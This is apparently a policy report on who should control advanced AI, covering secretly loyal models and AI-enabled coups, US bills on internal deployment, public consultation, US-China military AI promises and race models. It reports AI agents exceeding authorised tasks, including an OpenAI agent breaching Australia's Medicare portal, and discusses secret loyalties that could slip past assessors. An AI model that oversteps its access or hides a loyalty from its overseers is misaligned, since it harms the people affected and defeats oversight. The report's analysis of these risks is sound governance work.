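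IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson said a model can be dangerous even if it never leaves the company, and that Anthropic might delay its work or withhold models despite the expense. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training for one recent model to strengthen security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases.

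OpenAI's answer covers releases, while Anthropic's also covers models that are not released. Keeping a model internal protects the public from criminals who would misuse it, but it also removes several checks that depend on release. SB 53, for example, requires a public report on a new model only when the company makes it available to others. Customers and independent researchers cannot find faults in a model they cannot use, and Transluce may not publish what it learns about an internal model. The company's staff would also have a tool that nobody else has.

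### Loyal AI workers and the need for cooperation

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research group Forethought (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), considers where such an advantage could lead. Even dictators have always needed many people to cooperate with them. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can resign and workers can strike. If AI systems could do all of these people's work, a few leaders would no longer need their cooperation.

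The more people a plan needs, the more likely it is that someone will refuse. Suppose a plan needs 100 people, and each has a 5% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that everyone cooperates is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If AI systems that never refuse replace all but five of them, it rises to 77%. In reality, people influence one another and a single refusal may not stop a plan, but each person a leader has to ask might also warn others.

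Copies of an AI model do not refuse independently in this way. Whether a developer has trained a model to obey one leader or to refuse, every copy may do the same. Much of the power to refuse therefore passes from many employees to the few people who control the training. In the dice experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people also refused to cheat far more often than the models did.

Davidson and colleagues describe three dangers. A leader could openly deploy AI systems that are loyal to him personally, for instance in an army. Someone inside a company could give models a secret loyalty, which they might pass on when they help to train their successors. Or a small group could have exclusive access to systems that are exceptionally good at strategy, cyberattacks or weapons design. A small number of secretly loyal military systems could be enough for a coup, because past coups have succeeded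 with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

Under the proposed safeguards against these dangers, developers would train models to refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks, and have experts check them for secret loyalties. Developers would also record and supervise internal use, and share powerful capabilities with several independent groups so that none had exclusive access. Governments would require the AI systems they buy to follow the law, not the wishes of an individual official.

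One objection is that current AI systems cannot do most of what a coup requires. They can plan the occupation of a parliament building but cannot guard it. A technology company also depends on electricity, data centres and banks, which a government could cut off. The objection is persuasive for a coup by a chief executive in 2026, but much less so for one by a head of state who already commands an army and is adding autonomous weapons to it.

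Competition is another protection. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several Chinese companies have strong models, so a group that misused one would face opponents with strong models of their own. That protection would weaken if one company's models sped up its research so much that its rivals fell far behind. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled does not show that this is happening, since rivals may be accelerating too.

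Making a model loyal may also be harder than the argument assumes. OpenAI could not get GPT-6.1 Astra to stay reliably within its authorised tasks, and a plotter would face the same difficulty. But a model too unreliable for a plotter to trust would be dangerous for other reasons.

Giving more groups access to a powerful model is a safeguard, but it also creates more places from which someone could steal or misuse the model. The people the safeguards are meant to restrain would also have to choose to adopt them, unless a board, a government or a determined group of employees insisted.

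Outside assessors could help, but their tests might miss a model that an executive had secretly made loyal to himself. Apollo will test whether OpenAI's models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and such a model might pass because it would be doing what one of its developers intended. To catch it, an assessor would have to test whether the model ever refuses improper orders from senior executives, and check the training records to see who had changed its instructions.

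## Bills and public consultations that would change who decides

No American law requires an AI company to get permission before it lets a model run its research. Companies follow their own procedures and report some of the risks to California. Four 2026 proposals in Congress would give someone other than the company a veto. Hashim, Irwin and Ford compare three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026): the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. The fourth, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, dates from September, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026). None had become law by early December.

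| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Trigger | Liability rule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | Fines for developers; outside verifiers largely immune from lawsuits | In the House since July; under revision |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Any release of an advanced model | Hashim and colleagues mention none | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |
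| SAFE AI Act | The Secretary of Commerce, with government evaluators inside companies | Failure to meet federal standards, or unacceptable danger | Developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties | Discussion draft |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, through a ban; the bill would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence | A system that counts as superintelligence or has "precursor" traits | Prohibition, apparently with criminal penalties | Introduced in September |

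### What the four proposals would do

The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) relies mainly on private inspectors. Its strictest rules apply to companies that over three years have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each must hire a verifier, a private organisation licensed by a new under secretary of commerce. At least every six months, the verifier reports on whether the company's safety arrangements are adequate, including for models the company uses only internally. The verifier can recommend changes, and the company has 14 days to describe its response. The text sets a fine for failing to respond, but not for rejecting the advice.

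Only the Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model, and only after finding a present or impending risk of a catastrophe. The threshold for a catastrophe is the same as in California's SB 53, and one possible cause is a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A verifier who finds such a risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary needs a new finding to renew it. If the company asks for a hearing, the Secretary has to justify the order. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

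Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this model of verification, argues that competing verifiers can keep up with the technology better than fixed rules can, and that they would be accountable for real-world outcomes. The July text holds verifiers accountable mainly through their licences. The under secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and the company ignored the warning. Victims could hardly ever sue a verifier, because they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct had caused a death or serious injury. Fathom wants the government to have more ways to act before a catastrophe is imminent.

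Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, announced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners in the summer at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July. The delay was formally voluntary, so the government did not have to meet a legal test or offer an appeal, though a licensing law could require both.

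The SAFE AI Act goes further than either. Government evaluators would test models before a company deployed them, internally or externally, and the Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or how much they put into developing them. CAISI could also require companies to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Most of these measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once.

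A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would leave less to officials' judgement and would pause advanced AI development. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes a summary of the bill, which defines superintelligence partly as systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". What counts as superintelligence would depend heavily on how a court reads "match", because a model can outperform most mathematicians and still manage an office badly. Reason interprets the bill as covering AI that people already use.

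All four sets of sponsors will have to start again if their bills have not passed when the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They will still need Republican votes to reach the 60 senators normally needed to end debate, and many more to override a veto. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation of AI in favour of voluntary commitments.

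The SAFE draft has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs' office, quotes Maloy as wanting room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Republican Jay Obernolte co-wrote the original FRONTIER Act but has not formally joined Trahan's revised version. The July text would have overridden state laws such as California's on catastrophic risk. The revision would let stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), though Trahan had not released its full text by 29 November.

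### A company that wants a model to run its research

Suppose a company has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the FRONTIER Act's threshold. It wants the model to choose experiments, write the code and train its own successor, while two employees read a weekly summary. The company does not plan to release the model.

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the company could go ahead. It would have to publish how it decides on internal use, and its verifier might object. If the verifier's report arrived on 1 June, the company would have until 15 June to describe its response, and the verifier would have another week to judge that response. The company could then continue unless the Secretary found that a catastrophe was imminent, which would be hard to establish if the research had so far produced only a better model.

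A company with little revenue might not need a verifier. The strictest rules apply only to developers with both high spending and $5 billion in revenue, so a laboratory that spent $20 billion and sold nothing would be exempt from them unless an affiliate had the revenue. The Secretary could still issue an emergency order against it. The under secretary could raise the thresholds in the July text but not lower them. If better methods let a company train an equally capable model with less computing power, that model could fall outside the law.

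The MONITOR Act, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, requires approval before release. The company might therefore not need approval until it wanted to release the successor, when the first model would already have built it.

The SAFE draft fits this case best because evaluators would test the model before it started work. CAISI could then require a researcher to approve each experiment, but it would also have to specify how many reviewers the company needed, as with the bank's refused loans. If the model broke into another company's computers to look for data, the developer would be liable even though nobody had told the model to do so.

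The Sanders–Casar bill would stop the project if the model met the bill's definition of superintelligence or had one of the precursor traits. According to Reason, Casar said in November that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) was a priority for the next Congress. That ban would address this example directly, without a court first having to compare the model with a human mind.

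### Asking people what AI should decide

Americans seem to want more AI regulation. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg survey in which 65% of respondents, and 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. But people can want tighter rules for AI companies and still be happy for AI to make some public decisions.

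In each round of its Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asks roughly 1,000 people in more than 60 countries about AI and has them vote on one another's written answers. Participants come from online panels, which leave out people without internet access, so the margin of error for a random sample of that size, about three percentage points, does not apply. An average of fewer than 20 people per country is also too few to compare countries. No government or company has to act on the answers.

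For *European Tech Insights* (2021), IE University in Madrid asked 2,769 people in 11 countries how they would feel about reducing the number of members of their national parliament and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. Among Europeans, 51% were in favour. Support reached 66% in Spain, while 69% of British respondents were against. The question combined two proposals, so someone who mainly wanted fewer politicians could support it without much faith in AI.

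Citizens' juries give a small group time to learn about a subject before they give their views. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) reports on two British juries of 18 people, each of which met for five days. Jurors chose between AI systems that differed in accuracy and in how well they could explain their results. They preferred accuracy for stroke diagnosis and kidney transplants, but for recruitment and criminal justice they valued an explanation at least as much as accuracy. A poll on only whether people trust AI would miss this difference. The juries informed guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, which did not have to follow their views.

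AI companies have also consulted the public but kept the final decision. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results and later chose one principle, on respect for disabled people, to add to those it used for Claude.

A government can bind itself more firmly by promising in advance what it will do with a consultation's result. In 2004 British Columbia asked 160 randomly chosen citizens to recommend a voting system, and promised to put any change they proposed to a referendum. In the 2005 vote, 57.7% supported their proposal, but the government had set the threshold at 60%, so the old system stayed.

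### Who counts as affected

Global Dialogues includes people who live far from any AI company because AI may affect them too. This reflects what political philosophers call the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, Goodin (2007) defends the principle as a way to decide who should have a vote in a democracy. A group cannot settle that by voting, because someone must first decide who may vote. Existing borders settle it in practice, but they are mostly accidents of history.

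The principle is hard to contain because whom a decision affects depends on which option wins, and that depends on who votes. If Congress allowed automated AI research, an accident might harm people in Kenya. If it banned the research, Kenyans might lose a medicine the research would have found. Goodin argues that we must therefore include everyone whom any possible option might affect, which gives almost everybody a vote on almost everything. He accepts this conclusion in principle and considers second-best arrangements, such as limiting what a state may do to outsiders. Critics reject the principle because an electorate of eight billion could not discuss or settle thousands of questions a year.

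One reply keeps the principle but gives people unequal influence. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that a person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. A patient would then have more say over a hospital's diagnostic system than a taxpayer who helps fund it. This works less well for automated research, because experts disagree about whether the stakes are a few jobs or everyone's survival.

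Other philosophers replace "affected" with a narrower test. Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, argues that the people a law coerces must be able to take part in making it. This makes the group smaller but can exclude people who are harmed. For instance, American law coerces OpenAI but not the Australians whose Medicare data portal an OpenAI agent breached.

Australia could also have a say without a vote in Congress. It could have a right to prompt notice of a breach or to a hearing before an American regulator, and its citizens could have a right to compensation. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would require companies to report a loss of control to the under secretary within 72 hours, whether or not anyone had been hurt. A duty to tell foreign governments as well would have informed the Australian government months earlier.

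### Who should give permission

Regulators can act faster than Congress once they have their powers, and they can learn more than most outsiders because the law can give them access to a company's models and staff. But they need enough staff of their own to use that access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), discussing a different proposal, warns that a requirement to test models before release is only as strong as CAISI's capacity. It adds that with about five leading laboratories to inspect, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. A verifier under the FRONTIER Act would depend on fees from the company it was judging, despite the bill's rules on conflicts of interest.

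A president might also capture a regulator. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Charlie Bullock, who thinks rulemaking and emergency shutdown powers are the easiest for a president to abuse against a company he dislikes. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this a practical concern. Anthropic's own draft bill would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge to halt a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The company has an obvious interest in weak shutdown powers, but involving a judge would be a real protection against abuse. The FRONTIER Act provides for court review only after the order has taken effect. In an emergency, acting before review is safer for the public, and the 45-day limit reduces the damage if the Secretary was wrong.

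Legislatures have the best claim to legitimacy, because voters chose their members and can remove them, but they are slow. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of those bills had reached the House floor, and quoted Obernolte calling the process "frustratingly slow". Members of Congress also know much less than a laboratory does about its models, and both companies and campaigners bring them ready-made proposals. Congress is better suited to deciding whether companies may automate research at all than to judging a particular model. If the law relies on a detailed definition, though, Congress will have to pass another law to correct any mistake in it.

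Randomly chosen citizens are hard to lobby because nobody knows beforehand who they will be, and they have no seat or political career to protect. But whoever picks the experts and writes the question can still steer them. The British jurors handled a difficult trade-off after five days, but that is too little time to learn to find a hidden flaw in a model. Organising a jury also takes too long for an emergency. Jurors resemble the public more closely than Congress does, but voters cannot remove them, and in Bovens's terms they answer to no forum for a bad decision.

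Companies know their models best and can stop one within minutes. Liability gives them a reason to use that knowledge to prevent harm such as a break-in, because they would have to pay for it. But liability works poorly when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. For example, a project to automate research might earn a company $1 billion but carry a one-in-1,000 chance of a $2 trillion disaster. The expected damage is $2 billion, so the project does more harm than good. But a company worth $300 billion can lose only that much, which makes its own expected loss $0.3 billion, so it would go ahead.

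Competition adds to the pressure. Schiff calls it a "collective action problem" in which a company that puts safety first risks falling behind. In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups argue separately, on grounds of legitimacy, that the government, "not AI companies", should set binding safety standards. Even a careful and solvent company would have no mandate to accept a risk on behalf of people who never agreed to it.

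Liability alone is therefore too weak a control on automated research, and voting on each model would be too slow. The remaining option is a regulator that can block the research before it starts, within limits set by Congress and subject to court review. The SAFE draft comes closest to this, provided that companies do not automate their research during the 18 months before most of the draft takes effect.

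A regulator's expertise would still not settle how much risk is acceptable. The July text of the FRONTIER Act requires verifiers to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model might be expected to lead to drugs that save 500 lives, but also have a one-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people. The average loss is 100 lives, so a verifier who compared averages would approve the model. Many people would reject it, and neither side would be making a technical error. A citizens' jury could set the acceptable level of risk, and the verifier could then check whether the model exceeded it.

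## What the United States and China have agreed on human control of military decisions

The bills before Congress would apply to American companies. Neither the United States nor China can limit which decisions the other's armed forces hand to AI, so each depends on what the other will promise. By December 2026 the two governments had affirmed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons and had agreed to tell each other about AI incidents. A member of President Trump's cabinet said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in other military decisions, but no written statement included that.

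### The promises of 2024 and September 2026

President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Lima in November 2024, two months before Trump returned to office. Both affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China's official summary made the same point, as Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told journalists that the two countries had never made such a statement before. According to the White House transcript *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he also said that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI, and that he had no assurance Trump would carry out the agreement.

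The promise of human control covers the decision but not the information behind it. Suppose early-warning software predicts that missiles will land in ten minutes. The president still chooses whether to retaliate but has no time to check the warning, so much of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, meaning effective control over a decision, has passed to the software and the people who built it.

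At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. Both measures appear in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) and in the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The American list also includes an agreement to call the technology "super intelligence" (SI), which the Chinese list omits and still calls "AI". Neither list limits which military decisions may be delegated to AI, though the Chinese list includes a commitment by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

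The governments still had to agree on what counts as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country might qualify. Each government would first have to make its own companies report such events. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An event like the OpenAI agent's breach of Australia's Medicare portal might count as an incident by Triolo's standard but not by Chan's.

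### Two accounts of the Shenzhen talks

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed on military uses of AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him putting this in three ways:

- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
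- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation" should start without a human being involved.

The Chinese account was more general. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which cites the state news agency Xinhua, Xi called on both countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026), gives the same version. Neither report mentions military decisions, and both present human control as something Xi urged, not as a commitment the two leaders had made.

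VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the military agreement was not in any written statement released after the talks. The US and Chinese leaders did issue a written declaration that day with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

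Bessent may have accurately described a conversation that China preferred not to write down, or he may have turned Xi's general remark into something more specific. China has not denied his account, but its silence leaves Chinese officials free to say later that they promised less. Trump was vaguer than Bessent. He told reporters that the two sides had agreed on some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

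Other governments also sought agreements that month. On 9 November France's president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about 50 leaders, company executives and researchers, some by video link. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the resulting Paris Call commits developers to let qualified outsiders evaluate their models and to build in ways to interrupt them. Policymakers promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. The US Treasury secretary took part, but neither the US nor China signed, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement included no timetable or sanctions.

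On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). A framework without the US and China would leave out the two countries whose rivalry creates much of the military problem.

### Why rivals may hand over more than either wants

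The US and Chinese armed forces both want to act faster. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to speed up its decisions and act before its adversaries can. In September, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, Frudd reports. Either side can cite the other's programme to justify its own.

Suppose the United States and China can each keep human approval for attacks or automate them. The table lists the American result first, and higher numbers are better.

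| | China keeps human approval | China automates |
|---|---|---|
| **The US keeps human approval** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **The US automates** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both countries do best when both keep human approval. But if China automates, the US gets 1 by keeping approval and 2 by automating, so it also automates. The US choice therefore depends on how much it trusts China to keep human approval. If the US thinks the probability of that is *p*, keeping approval is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) and automating is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is one half, and keeping approval is better when *p* is higher.

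Restraint requires much more trust if the slower side might lose a war. That side's payoff could then be −5 instead of 1, and to hold back, the US would need to be at least 87.5% sure that China would not automate. A US government that was only 80% sure would automate. If China reasoned the same way, it would automate too, and both would get 2 instead of 4.

Each of the competing landlords in the RealPage case earned more by cutting the rent, whatever the other did. In the table above, by contrast, a country that trusts its rival has no reason to cheat, so even an unenforced promise could help if the other side believed it. But Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". If he is right and automating alone is worth 5 instead of 3, each country does better by automating, whatever its rival does. A promise would then be worth little without enforcement. Much of the disagreement about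 such agreements is over which set of numbers is closer to the truth.

### A model of a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model of several teams competing to develop the first very powerful AI. They had companies or countries in mind, and the rules are simple:

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ.
2. Each chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins.
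3. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, and in a disaster everyone gets 0.
4. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows any capability, even its own, and that all have chosen the same *s*. One team considers cutting its safety by a small amount δ. This raises its chance of winning by δ/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *es*, so it gains *es*δ/μ. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it δ/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

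*s* = μ/(*en*),

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. A larger μ means more, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so weaker teams take more risk. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. If the leader were any safer, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake. With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, these formulas give the following chances of disaster.

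| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information raises the danger because it lets teams see when a race is close. Two teams with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.4 would both choose full safety if they didn't know those numbers. If they do know them, the leader lowers its safety level to 0.1 to stay ahead, which means a 90% chance of disaster. Learning that it is far ahead doesn't make a team any safer, because it would have chosen full safety anyway.

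Adding a team can sometimes lower the risk slightly. When *e* is only 0.1, μ is 1 and teams know their own capability, going from two teams to three lowers the risk from 39.4% to 37.5%, because the best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two. Reducing enmity can help much more. With three teams that know nothing and μ at 2, halving *e* from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk from 33% to zero.

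The US and China seem closer to the dangerous end of the model, where hostile rivals know that the lead between them is small and there is very little safety. Bessent says the US is ahead and must stay ahead. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

But the model assumes that one winner takes everything, that safety always slows a team down, and that the teams can't make agreements. The second assumption only partly fits armies, since a weapon that might hit its own side is of limited use however quickly a country builds it. The result about information also needs care when applied to the new dialogue. Learning how capable a rival is may be dangerous, but the two countries in the payoff table needed to learn that the other had kept its promises. Before Shenzhen, Bessent expected the two sides to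 exchange methods for testing models and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing such methods could reduce how much safety slows both countries down, without revealing which one leads.

### When one optimist is enough

A group can also go too far without any rivalry. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers people who all want the same good outcome and who each judge separately whether a step that affects everyone is worthwhile. If any one of them can act alone, the most optimistic judgement decides whether the step is taken, and that judgement is often the one with the largest error.

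Suppose five countries each consider letting software launch retaliatory missile strikes without human approval. The idea is bad, but each country has an independent 10% chance of misjudging it and going ahead. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With 20 countries, it would be about 88%.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which each actor gives weight to the others' views before acting alone. If the five countries went ahead only when at least three agreed, the chance of a mistake would fall below 1%. This assumes their errors are independent. If all five relied on the same flawed test, they would tend to make the same mistake, and a vote would not prevent it.

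Vetoes can block good treaties. If a good treaty needs all five signatures and each country has an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the treaty fails 41% of the time. It is also hard for rivals to defer to each other's judgment. An American general who hears Chinese officials call a weapon too dangerous may suspect that they only want to delay it.

### Losing control without choosing to

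*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control over their societies without anyone deciding to give it up and without any AI system seizing power. Governments, companies and armies serve people partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Institutions that keep people in roles where they are slower or more expensive than AI fall behind their competitors, and the most automated ones gain the money and influence to change laws and public opinion in their favour.

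An army might remove humans from command through a series of sensible steps, without anyone ever proposing it. Suppose that each year officers hand over the tenth of their remaining duties that software now does better. After ten years they would still perform about 35% of their original duties, and after 20 years about 12%. Officers who no longer practise a task also become worse at judging how well the software does it, which makes the next transfer easier to justify.

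Here the leaders may lose control too, whereas in the coups that Davidson and colleagues describe, a leader wants the power that AI workers make available.

Someone at every step could still refuse to hand over a task, so "competition" is not a sufficient answer when a parliament asks who handed it over. But an officer who refuses can keep only one task under human control, and may suffer for it if a rival army becomes faster.

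Others reply that loyal AI systems would help, since people could ask them to point out a gradual loss of control and find ways to stop it. Such advice might solve the problem inside one country. Between rivals, though, a loyal system might correctly tell a general that their side would lose the war if it alone slowed down. The general would then also need an agreement with the other side.

People might also keep their influence through votes and property even if nobody needed their work. Retired people, for example, have considerable political power in many democracies. Kulveit and colleagues worry that these rights may not last once governments no longer depend on the people who hold them. States that live on oil revenue offer a partial comparison. Many respond poorly to their citizens, but Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, remained one. This suggests that strong institutions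 can survive a change in where a government gets its money, though oil never replaced Norway's soldiers and civil servants.

The argument is a forecast, and no one has yet measured how much control has already moved in this way. Some lawmakers want to act before anyone does. According to Frudd, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June that aim to preserve human judgment and protect soldiers' skills as the US military adopts AI. Neither has passed.

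### What would count as a breach

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the Shenzhen agreement, what makes a military action "major", or how much a human must do. Bessent's three wordings lead to different answers in ordinary cases.

| Example | Humans involved in any military decision | No autonomy in major actions | No major operation starts without a human |
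|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's defences shoot down an incoming missile before anyone can react | Breach | Probably no breach | No breach |
| A general starts an air campaign, and software then chooses and attacks 300 targets | Breach | Probably a breach | No breach |
| Software plans an invasion, and an officer approves the plan after ten seconds | Depends on what "involved" means | Depends on what "autonomous" means | Probably no breach |

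The first wording would prohibit some defensive systems that work only because they are fast, so neither military is likely to accept a literal reading of it. The third would allow almost everything after the initial order, and is close to the current US position that choosing where, when and why to use a weapon can be enough human judgment.

Even a precise promise would be hard to verify. A satellite can photograph missile silos, but a drone that waits for human approval looks the same as one that does not, and a software update could remove the approval step overnight. Inspectors who read the code might find that step, but they would also learn how the weapon chooses targets, which few armies would reveal to a rival.

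The two countries might accept some partial checks. Each side could record every approval and give the other a digital fingerprint of each day's records, a short code that would no longer match the records if anyone altered them. After a disputed attack, the side that carried it out could hand over its records, and the other could confirm that nobody had rewritten them. This would not prove that the entries were true when written, or that the officer had read anything before approving.

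Observers could also attend an exercise and cut the radio link between a drone and its operator. If the drone kept attacking new targets, it did not need approval for each one. If it stopped, the observers would know only how its owner had set it up that day.

The nuclear promise is easier to define, because few people can order a nuclear strike and any use of the weapons would be obvious. But it is no easier to check in advance, because outsiders might learn that a country had automated its response only after it had launched its missiles, when holding anyone accountable would hardly matter.

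For conventional weapons, the two governments could at least agree on examples. Liao told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He also sees a lack of concrete scenarios for how an AI error might start or escalate a war, and wants governments to work through them "before paying a terrible price". The planned memorandum between the two militaries could list such examples, starting with whether the general in the table has to approve each of the 300 targets.
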